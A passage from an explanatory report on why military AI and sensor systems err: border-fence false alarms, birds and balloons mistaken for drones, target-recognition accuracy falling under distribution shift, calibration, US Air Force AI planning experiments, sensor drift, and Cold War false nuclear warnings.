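The army hoped that AI would solve the false-alarm problem by telling people from animals. Its 5th Division became a test site in 2022, and Korea Pro's *Artificial intelligence takes center stage in South Korea's defense strategy* (2024) lists the equipment reportedly deployed there: robot cameras on rails along the fence, radars that see through foliage, and thermal devices with AI that distinguishes human from animal movement. Military authorities projected that about 100 soldiers with such equipment could do the work of 500. The article also cites a recent policy study, which it doesn't name, for the claim that the technology has a false-alarm rate of "just 1%".

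The source does not say what the 1 per cent is a share of, and the possible meanings give very different results. If the AI checks the 320 daily false alarms at an outpost and wrongly passes 1 per cent of them to the guards, they get about three a day instead of 320. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of video frames, a single camera produces 26,000 false alarms a day. The figure could also mean that 1 per cent of alarms are false, a precision of 99 per cent, but that is hard to believe on a border where almost nobody crosses. With one intruder for every 48,000 harmless triggers, the AI could wrongly pass only about one harmless trigger in five million.

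Even on the favourable reading, the filter will sometimes miss an intruder by mistaking a crawling man for a boar. A filter that checks only the fence's alarms could not have caught the gymnast, because the fence raised no alarm. AI that watches the camera images continuously could have, but it would have to tell intruders from every animal in view, not just those that touch the fence.

There is little public evidence from the field, and most of it is discouraging. The procurement agency credits the 22nd Division's new cameras with fewer false alarms, but Majumdar's *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems* gives no count from before or after. When the army first promoted AI surveillance in that division, a military official quoted by Yang said that no officer there understood what the equipment was or how it worked.

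For the much larger project to replace the system along the rest of the front, three companies tested their equipment in the 9th Division's area in 2025. All three fell short of the army's requirements, according to 전 (2026), *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’*, an article in the newspaper Herald Business. The agency advertised the contract again in March 2026 and tested equipment from two companies, but both failed because their equipment raised too many false alarms.

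The limit was an average of five false alarms a month for every 500 metres of the detection system. Along a front of roughly 250 kilometres, that would allow about 80 a day in total, a quarter of what a single outpost had in 2020. The agency is reportedly considering whether the requirements or the test conditions were too strict. But the limit was less severe than it looks, because the testers did not count alarms that animals, wind or rain had set off. They recorded those separately as "unnecessary alarms" and failed nobody for them, because the agency reasoned that a system which reacts to a deer has sensed its surroundings correctly. They are false alarms by this report's definition, because no threat was there, and a guard still has to check them.

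So the bidders failed on the easier part of the problem, alarms caused by faults in the system itself. The verdict didn't depend on how well their AI rejects animals, which was the main reason for buying it, or on winter performance, since the trials ran from June to November. The results also can't show whether the new equipment is better than the old, because the 2020 figure includes alarms from birds and wind, the 2026 limit excludes them, and 전 does not report by how much the two companies exceeded that limit.

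In November 2026 the National Assembly's defence committee voted to cut the project's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5 billion, and told the agency to rewrite the requirements to fit real conditions in the field. That instruction could conflict with the agency's own review. Relaxing the limit would let a supplier pass, as it did with the first system, but the outposts would then have to deal with the alarms, and the army plans to withdraw most of the soldiers who would check them.

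### Birds and balloons taken for drones

The arithmetic is similar for radars that look for small drones, with birds in place of the deer. At about 12:59 on 13 September 2026, Lithuania announced a possible air threat in and around its capital. The authorities closed Vilnius airport, and NATO sent at least one fighter jet from a base in the north of the country to look. The jet's crew saw that the object was a flock of birds, and the airport reopened within 38 minutes, according to Sytas's Reuters report, *Lithuania says drone sighting turns out to be flock of birds* (2026). Residents who had gone to shelters could leave, according to Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026).

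Neither report mentions AI, and better software might not have helped. Lithuania's crisis centre explained that birds and drones can leave similar marks on initial radar readings. If the marks are alike, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and such a mark hardly changes the odds that a drone is there, whether a person or software interprets it. Those odds were not negligible to begin with, because military drones from the war in Ukraine had been straying into the airspace of the Baltic states and Finland. Sending a jet was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, and it worked because a pilot can tell birds from drones by sight, while another sweep of the same radar might not have distinguished them.

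In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection apparently fired a high-energy laser in Texas at what it took for a Mexican drug cartel's drone. The object seems to have been a party balloon, an unnamed US official told NPR (2026). One of two unnamed sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also described it as a balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration, in a dispute with the Pentagon over the laser, closed the airspace over El Paso for what it said would be ten days, then reopened it within hours. Officials first blamed cartel drones for the closure but later attributed it to tests of the laser, Crellin (2026) reports in *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing*. Because the sources are anonymous and the official account changed, the object was probably, but not certainly, a balloon. It is also unclear what sensor or software,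 if any, had identified it as a drone.

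## How AI models err when conditions change

Real systems' detection and false-alarm rates are less steady than those of the radar in the earlier tables, which stayed the same however many hostile contacts appeared. A model's error rates depend on how closely a scene resembles its training images, and they can rise several-fold when a force moves its cameras to another country, height or season. This problem is called distribution shift, and Project Maven's developers encountered it in their first days in the Middle East.

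### From pixels to a score

A recognition model receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million of them, three for each pixel. The model's first layer multiplies the numbers in each small patch by a set of weights and adds up the results, so that the sum is high at, say, an edge between a dark area and a light one. The next layer does the same with those sums, and its output may be high where two edges form a corner. After dozens of layers, perhaps a thousand numbers remain, which engineers call features. During training, software adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on labelled images, so nobody decides what each feature stands for.

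The last step turns the features into scores. For each label on its list, the model calculates another weighted sum, a raw score with no fixed scale. Suppose a picture gets a raw score of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car". A common formula, softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total:

Score for "tank" = e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 ÷ 64.7 = 0.84

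"Truck" gets 0.11 and "car" 0.04. Suppose the next picture shows a combine harvester, which never appeared in the training images. Its features fit all three labels badly, and the raw scores are 1, −1 and −2. The score for "tank" is again 0.84, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, which are the same as before. Softmax always divides 100 per cent among the labels on the list, and this list has no option for "none of these".

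Many object detectors score each label separately, so all the scores can be low. Their training images also include plenty of empty background, which teaches them to ignore background of the same kinds. But training doesn't determine what score a detector should give an object missing from those images, such as a harvester. The score may be low, or it may be high because some of the harvester's features resemble a tank's. The model has no measure of how far a new image is from its training images unless developers add one.

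### Why military data make this worse

Developers of driverless cars can film more of the scenes that are unfamiliar to their systems, but armed forces often can't. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pedestrians and streetlights are easier to photograph than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles, and that a force may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of military vehicle images that the Dutch research organisation TNO compiled from public sources. It has about 50 images of each of 18 vehicle types, and most are sharp, with the vehicle in the middle. By comparison, the civilian dataset used to train most of the detectors in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*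 (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) has 328,000 images.

The viewing angle matters because a tank seen from the side has wheels, a hull and a gun, while from directly above it looks like a rectangle with a line sticking out. Radar is even more sensitive to angle. Fairly small changes can alter which parts of a target return the strongest echoes, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field.

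Enemies also cause errors deliberately, with camouflage and decoys. Camouflage breaks up the outline that a model learned from photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, so the model may miss the target. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", but in much of modern war targets are camouflaged. Decoys cause false alarms. An inflatable tank closely resembles the training pictures, so a model working from the image alone should give it a high score, and training on more pictures of real tanks won't help. Developers need pictures of decoys, or a sensor that measures something the decoy lacks, such as engine heat. Snow, smoke, rain and dirty or failing sensors also alter images without any enemy effort.

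Developers fill gaps in the training data with computer-generated images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that simulation is the only practical option because nobody can record every combination of target and setting with a real radar. But simulators simplify the physics, and models trained on their images do poorly on real measurements. Such a model faces a distribution shift from its first day in service, even without any enemy action. The paper proposes combining images from two simulators that work on different principles, in the hope that together they cover more of the variety in real images.

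### When confidence stays high and accuracy falls

If a model's stated confidence fell along with its accuracy, users would at least have a warning. Calibration is how closely the two match. Testers measure it by grouping the model's answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. In the invented example below, a model classifies 1,000 vehicles in the region its training images came from and 1,000 in a new region.

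| Stated confidence | Answers, familiar region | Correct | Answers, new region | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 500 | 225 (45%) |
| 75% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 300 | 105 (35%) |
| 55% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| **All answers** | **1,000** | **850 (85%)** | **1,000** | **380 (38%)** |

In the familiar region the model is perfectly calibrated, with average confidence and accuracy both at 85 per cent. In the new region its accuracy falls by 47 points, but someone watching the screen would see average confidence fall by only four points, to 81 per cent.

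A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. A model that gave every vehicle a confidence of 85 per cent, and was right about 85 per cent of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help an analyst decide which vehicles to check. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct once someone has measured it. If the model is right only 45 per cent of the time in the new region when it reports 95 per cent confidence, the software can display 45 instead. But measuring this takes a few hundred labelled pictures from the region, which a force that has just arrived doesn't have.

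In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, said that an experimental target-recognition program had done well under ideal conditions. According to Defense One, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor with a slanting view. When the Air Force switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its stated confidence was about 90 per cent.

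The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate, not the result of an earlier test. Simpson blamed the training data and not the algorithm. That explains the low accuracy better than the high confidence, since a program with the same gaps in its data could have given low confidence scores to anything missing from that data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the trial can't show which of them caused the errors. Simpson didn't say how many images were used or what counted as a right answer, and the Air Force seems to have published nothing more about the trial since.

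### Maven's 60 per cent

In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. These figures appear in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the comparison originated in a February 2024 Bloomberg article. Maven was trained largely on desert scenes, and its success rate dropped in other environments.

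If both figures are detection rates, the analysts missed 16 of every 100 objects and Maven missed 40. Neither figure covers false alarms, and the summary omits whether the analysts worked on the same images and how long they had. The tests may also have been old by 2024. The Bloomberg article, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures for soldiers to confirm.

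Maven scored about 80 per cent on drone video in 2017, so its later score of 60 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. There seems to be no newer public score.

### What happened in tests published in 2026

Recent experiments show the cause more clearly because researchers can change one condition and hold the rest constant. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained an image-recognition network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in pictures from synthetic aperture radar, which uses echoes to image the ground by day or night and in any weather. The training pictures showed the vehicles in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network identified the right type in 96.8 per cent of other pictures from those settings. In pictures from a factory, a city and a wood, its accuracy was 22.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent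 for random guessing.

To find the source of the high score, Shaya repeated the training with parts of each picture blanked out. A network given only the ground still identified the correct vehicle 75.6 per cent of the time in the training settings, but only 6.9 per cent of the time in the new ones. A network given only the vehicle and a narrow margin around it scored 30.8 per cent in the new settings, eight points more than the network given the whole picture. Training strengthens any feature that helps separate the labels. The ground did this in the training settings, but relying on it caused errors in the new ones. Most of the drop in accuracy remained when the background was removed, so the ground explains only part of it.

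The same shortcut exists in MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1 per cent on the full images and 73.3 per cent on images with the vehicle removed, while random guessing would score 10 per cent. Researchers had known about the problem since about 2004, yet papers continued to report scores near 99 per cent without including this kind of test.

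Shaya then varied the angle at which the radar looked down, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks that learned from a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent on other pictures taken at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. The Air Force's switch from an oblique to a near-vertical view was a similar change, so a fall to 25 per cent no longer looks unusual. But Shaya's networks had only 230 pictures of each vehicle type, and larger training sets might reduce the drop.

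An armed force is more likely to have pictures of most vehicles from most angles, with a few gaps. Shaya imitated this by withholding pictures of ten of the 40 types at one angle. When the nearest pictures of those ten were 45 degrees away, the network identified them correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had pictures at the test angle. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the pictures of those ten as one of the other 30 types, as if it had learned to treat the angle as a clue. It identified the other 30 types correctly 68.6 per cent of the time, so a user would see a system that mostly works at that angle. If military vehicles behave the same way, the system would label a new enemy launcher as a familiar truck.

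Models that detect vehicles in infrared images also become less accurate when conditions change. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on infrared drone pictures from three collections. They measured its average precision, which combines precision and detection rate across all thresholds and is 100 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 63.3 on new pictures from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection filmed from a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth filmed from a height of 5 to 20 metres instead of roughly 40 to 120.

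When the researchers added real infrared pictures from the fifth collection to the training data, the detector's score on that collection rose to 52.3. The collection may also be harder than the others, but the detector had been missing at least half of its achievable score there because it hadn't been trained on those pictures.

Those studies used mostly civilian scenes. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage of people, cars, tanks and howitzers. A European defence project had filmed it at military sites in France and Norway, some of it in snow or rain or through trees. The footage was never public, so no developer could have trained on it. The best detector had an average precision of 29.3. On small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 under a stricter rule for how closely its box must fit the object. Some of the errors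 would not matter to a soldier. For example, the researchers drew their boxes around the whole tank, including the gun barrel, so a detector that found the tank but left out the barrel could score lower.

A single accuracy score can also hide large differences within one war. Alblas and colleagues ran one classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles, taken from three videos filmed in Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81 per cent on the first video, 45 on the second and 88 on the third. The researchers attributed the differences to video quality. The average of the three scores, 71 per cent, would not show how poorly the classifier did on the second video.

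Developers still publish much higher figures, which may well be correct for the test conditions. *YOLOatr* (2025), for instance, reports up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in recognising targets in infrared images at distances of up to 5,000 metres. It treats testing on "decorrelated" ranges, where training and test data overlap less, as a separate and harder problem.

### Errors in fluent text

Shaya's network could be wrong only by choosing the wrong name from a list of 40, but a language model has no such list. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, calculates a probability for every possible next token, adds a likely one and repeats. After "The brigade crossed the river on", it might give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.4 and "Wednesday" 0.3. These probabilities measure how well each word fits the text so far, given the patterns in the training data, not the strength of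 the evidence about the brigade. The sentence reads equally well with either day. If the user supplies the brigade's own reports, the correct day becomes far more likely because it is now in the text, but the model can still take the date from the wrong report.

An invented crossing in a summary is a kind of false alarm, which a tester can find by comparing each statement with the source documents. An omitted crossing is a miss, and to count misses the tester needs a separate list of what the summary should have contained. Small error rates also add up. If a summary contains 20 facts, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Readers may not look for the error because every sentence is worded with the same confidence.

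Plans are even harder to evaluate, because several may be good and they can't be checked against a photograph. The most complete public evidence on plans comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. The Air Force has not said which of the tools used were language models.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The first experiment, in April 2025, dealt with an early step in battle management, deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable when something appears on the screen. According to an official account, *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without help, then through similar scenarios with software that four companies and an Air Force team had just written. With the software, they made decisions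 in about a seventh of the time. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel described the tools' errors as "on par with human error". Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, because the crews always did the unaided run first.

In July 2025, the second experiment, DASH-2, gave six companies and an Air Force team two weeks to write software that chooses the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helped run the series, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that as 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said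 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software was only 16 times faster. The two officers were probably measuring different things. The lower figure might include the time people needed to read the options and choose, but neither article explains the difference.

The general added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A tired officer might miss this error because the weapon suits the target and the aircraft can carry it. The plan fails only because cloud blocks the sensor's view. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors like this take more expertise to correct than absurd ones.

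*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official account, says that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. That could be true even if many of the software's plans wouldn't work, provided that people under the same pressure also produced many unworkable plans. The only published percentage is for one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Ohlund estimated that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure does not come from a second test. A battle manager who took part told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message.

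A 70 per cent success rate is a bigger problem when the tools produce so many plans. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If three in ten were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad solutions, and nobody could check all 300 in the time available. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the share of valid plans among the top five would be a better measure of their usefulness than the share among all 300, but the Air Force didn't publish that figure.

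In the third experiment, DASH-3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan complete courses of action, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

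Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several qualifications, most of them from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, on unfamiliar systems and under stress. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews and the software received about 20 pages of background, which the crews tended to forget under pressure, while the best software retained it. The company behind the 97 per cent had also adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its tool could process. In a real crisis, there may be nobody available to do that, or no time.

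The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the best one after the event tends to overstate its performance, since some of its lead may be luck. The Air Force published no scores for the others. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work.

A more serious gap is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. DASH-3 therefore provides little evidence of whether the software had overcome the sort of mistake that put an infrared weapon under cloud two months earlier. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

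In a more ambitious experiment in May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools from different companies: one identified what had appeared, the next matched weapons or other resources to it, and the last wrote the courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain says that the team used to finish one task in 50 minutes to an hour and could now finish five or six with the software. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes another two-week run, which had ended by September, with a Space Force officer in charge of the crew. Neither article gives an error rate. The language models in military use in late 2026 have no comparable public figure for factual errors either, and benchmark scores from earlier years describe models that their makers have since replaced.

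### How far retraining and abstention help

Developers can fairly reply that a drop in performance under new conditions is a reason to retrain a model rather than abandon it. The infrared study supports this. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared pictures from the new collections to the training data, average precision rose from 50.8 to 67.5 on the similar collection and from 25.6 to 52.3 on the one filmed from low altitude, with no loss of precision on the original collections.

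Real infrared pictures of a future battlefield are hard to get, so the researchers also tried substitutes. They used image-generating software to turn ordinary colour pictures from the new collections into imitation infrared. The best mixture of these and plain grey versions of the same pictures raised the scores to 62.4 and 41.6, between 60 and 70 per cent of the improvement from real infrared. The grey pictures alone added about eight points, which suggests that much of the original drop came from unfamiliar scenes and viewpoints rather than from how objects look in infrared. One image generator sometimes moved the vehicles, so that the labels marked empty road, and the detector ended up 4.5 points below its starting score on both collections.

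*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study with authors from the US Army's research laboratory, reports gains of 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone. Such methods work when a force knows where it is going and has pictures of the place. They help less in detecting a weapon that nobody has photographed, and each retrained version needs testing again.

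Broader training data help less reliably than data from the place where a system will be used. Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities. One detector's average precision rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on military footage shot from the air, but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on footage shot from the ground. Shaya tested a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied even more on the background than one first trained on ordinary photographs, and it scored 16.8 per cent in the new settings. Spreading a fixed number of training pictures over more angles didn't help either.

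A system can abstain when its confidence is low, passing the picture to a person instead of giving an answer. If abstention depends on the model's own confidence, it works less well in unfamiliar conditions, where it is needed more. In the calibration example, suppose the software accepts only answers with a stated confidence of 95 per cent. In the familiar region, analysts would have 400 pictures to check, and 30 of the 600 accepted answers would be wrong. In the new region, they would have 500 to check, and 275 of the 500 accepted answers would still be wrong.

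A better trigger would measure how unfamiliar the picture is. One approach compares the picture's features with those of the training images and flags it if none are similar. Shaya proposes using the radar's angle, which the system already has. The software would calculate how far that angle is from the nearest reference picture of each candidate vehicle and call in an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya didn't test the rule, and its value depends on which vehicles count as candidates. If the software checks only the type that the network chose, it will miss most of the errors caused by an incomplete library, because the network usually mistook a vehicle with no pictures at that angle for a type that had them. If it checks all 40 types, one type with no pictures near an angle will send every picture from that angle to an analyst, including the many that the network identified correctly.

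Developers can also look for conditions in which a model performs poorly before anyone relies on it. Alblas and colleagues used software to group a classifier's test pictures by surroundings and describe each group in words, so that testers could see where errors were concentrated. When the researchers added artificial disturbances like those caused by weather and motion to pictures of dogs, the software identified them. The descriptions overlapped for pictures of military vehicles, which tend to appear in similar surroundings. The researchers don't consider the method ready to work without people.

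Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, favours keeping each use of planning software narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that people can check the software's work if they know roughly what the result should look like. An officer who handles infrared weapons every week would probably catch the mistake about the clouds, but might miss a similar one about a satellite or a Navy destroyer. Several battle managers in the 2025 experiments said they knew least about weapons and sensors from outside the Air Force.

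## How sensors, software and databases fail

An officer who knows infrared weapons can catch a bad plan only if the information on the screen is correct. A dirty lens, an inaccurate clock or an old map gives even a well-trained model wrong information, and retraining won't correct it. Some of the worst failures of military warning and air-defence systems involved no machine learning, but newer AI systems depend on the same kinds of sensors, clocks and records.

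### Sensor failures, from obvious to hidden

Sensor failures range from a blank screen to a perfect picture of the wrong thing.

| Failure | What the operator sees | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is dead | A black screen, or no new readings | Usually obvious |
| An enemy jams it | A lost signal, or a screen full of clutter | Usually obvious |
| The sensor is noisy | Grainy pictures, or readings that jump about | Obvious when severe |
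| Weather or dust blinds it | A grey or blurred picture | Obvious to someone watching the video, but not to someone who sees only alerts |
| The sensor drifts slowly | Plausible readings that are a little more wrong each day | Hidden |
| An enemy feeds it false signals | Plausible readings | Hidden if the signals are convincing |
| A harmless object looks like a threat | A correct picture of the object | Hidden, because nothing is broken |

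A dead sensor can go unnoticed if it normally has nothing to report. The loose screw on the South Korean border fence probably disabled a detector that would have been silent most nights anyway, so the guards had no reason to suspect a fault. The army counted 1.5 malfunctions a day in that system, but this figure includes only the ones somebody noticed.

Bad weather can halve a model's performance while the model keeps producing results. Maven's score fell from about 60 per cent to below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. An analyst who sees only Maven's boxes on a map may not know that the area is foggy.

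When a satellite navigation receiver is jammed, it loses its position and the crew know they have to navigate some other way, but a receiver that accepts false signals shows a wrong position that looks normal. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, describes a visit to Ukraine in July 2025. Jamming was so easy and widespread there that drone developers were concentrating on navigation without satellites. Their drones compare the camera's view with maps or aerial pictures loaded before the flight to work out the most likely position. This avoids the jamming but requires recent pictures, since snow or shelling can change a landscape.

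Hidden failures are the most dangerous because a recognition model still returns an answer, sometimes with high confidence, as it did with the combine harvester. On an analyst's map, a covered camera and an empty road both appear as "no truck". Guards can send a patrol to fill the gap, but only if they know the camera has failed.

Simple monitoring catches some of these faults. Software can check whether a picture is too dark, too blurred or identical to the one before it, and report a fault instead of a score. These checks will not flag a decoy if the picture is sharp and well lit.

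### Checking a reading against a prediction

Another way to find a faulty sensor is to compare each reading with what the system expected. A tracker is software that follows a moving object by predicting its next position and correcting the prediction after each reading. Suppose a tracker predicts that an aircraft will be 10,000 metres away, with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The standard deviation measures how widely readings normally scatter around the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of readings will fall within 50 metres of the prediction and 99.7 per cent within 150 metres. The sensor then reads 10,150 metres, which is at the edge of the wider range.

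Gap = (10,150 − 10,000) ÷ 50 = 3 standard deviations

A common "three-sigma" rule, named after the Greek letter for standard deviation, flags any sensor reading at least three standard deviations from its predicted value. A healthy sensor would produce a gap this large only about once in 370 readings. The software can then ignore the flagged reading, give it less weight or wait for another.

The 50 metres must include both the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor. If the two are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a prediction error of 40 metres and sensor noise of 30 metres give √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres. A designer who counted only the sensor noise would set the limit at 90 metres, three times 30, and the system would flag about 7 per cent of good readings.

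Even with the right limit, a sensor that takes ten readings a second would produce almost 100 false alarms an hour, so designers often require several flagged readings close together to trigger an alarm, as they do with video frames.

A flagged reading shows only that the sensor's measurement doesn't match the tracker's prediction. The sensor may be faulty, or the aircraft may have turned sharply. A tracker that discards every mismatched reading can lose an aircraft just as the pilot starts to evade.

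The check misses slow drift because the tracker updates its predictions using the faulty readings. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a fault adds another metre to the measured distance each time. The first faulty reading is one metre out, or 0.02 standard deviations. The tracker accepts it and shifts its next prediction accordingly, so the next reading is again only about a metre from the prediction. After ten minutes, the tracker places the aircraft 600 metres from its true position, four times the sudden jump that the rule caught, yet no reading has come near the limit. The tracker cannot distinguish the drift from an aircraft flying away slightly faster.

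To detect drift, a crew needs a reference that the faulty sensor has not influenced. They can point the sensor at a tower whose distance surveyors have measured, or compare the sensor's readings with those of a second sensor that doesn't share the fault.

### Detail lost after the sonar

Detail can also be lost after a sensor has recorded it. Vasankari's dissertation includes a study of the side-scan sonar that the Finnish Navy uses to hunt for mines in the Baltic Sea. The sonar sends out sound and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. The Navy supplied 1,299 pictures, which its operators had labelled as mines, mine-like objects, rocks or wrecks.

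Vasankari and colleagues trained several models on the pictures and combined the best ones, using another small network to weight each model. The best combination was 73.29 per cent accurate, with mines and mine-like objects counted as one class. Vasankari judged the models too unreliable for operational use. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors were mines labelled as rocks.

The dissertation attributes the result mainly to the small number of sonar images and to the system that supplied them, which had already processed them and reduced their resolution. The sonar may have recorded the detail that distinguishes a mine from a boulder, but this processing may have removed it before the images reached the models. The recorded positions of the objects were also imprecise. Determining how much each problem contributed would require training the same models on the original recordings.

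Keeping the original sonar recordings, together with the operators' labels, would be cheaper for a navy than buying a new sonar and might help more. The dissertation's abstract attributes the failure to "poor-quality sensor data", which could lead a reader to conclude that the navy needs a new sonar. Vasankari recommends designing military systems to save both the recordings and the labels. In Ukraine, drone pilots' stations could record video, but Vasankari was told that nobody used the recordings afterwards, at least in a coordinated way.

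### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

The best-known military false alarms came from systems that warn of nuclear attack. In 1979 data from an exercise appeared on live screens, in 1980 a chip failed, and in 1983 a satellite system registered sunlight as missiles. None of these systems used machine learning.

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, doubted the alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). He decided that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. No missiles arrived. The sensors had detected unusual sunlight passing through clouds, and the software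 had mistaken it for missiles.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Petrov started with very low odds of a five-missile attack, and an alarm from an unproven system didn't raise them enough to make one likely. His reasoning was sound, but it depended on an assumption about American plans. It would have failed if the United States had begun with a few missiles, for instance to destroy Soviet command posts before a larger attack.

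On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and at other US command posts. Data designed to simulate a realistic attack for training and testing had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations that would have detected a real attack, and none had recorded a launch. They recognised the alarm as false within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

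On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts falsely showed incoming missiles. A chip had failed in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other posts. To test the line, the equipment constantly sent messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip turned some zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the number of missiles changed without any pattern, the displays at different posts disagreed, and the sensors showed no attack. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

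A standard error check could have stopped the 1980 messages. The sending computer calculates a number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. The same check would not have helped in 1979, because the computers transmitted the simulated attack correctly. Catching that error would have required labeling the exercise data and programming live displays to reject any data with that label.

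The American officers had an advantage over Petrov because they could check the warning directly with the sensor stations, as the fault lay between the sensors and the screens. In Petrov's case the satellite system itself was wrong, so he had to judge whether its warning made sense. An AI model wouldn't necessarily have done better than he did because, as Messmer points out, there is little data from nuclear crises to train one on.

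### The Patriot's clock

A clear example of slow drift in a weapon system comes from the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by the US Congress's investigative office, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

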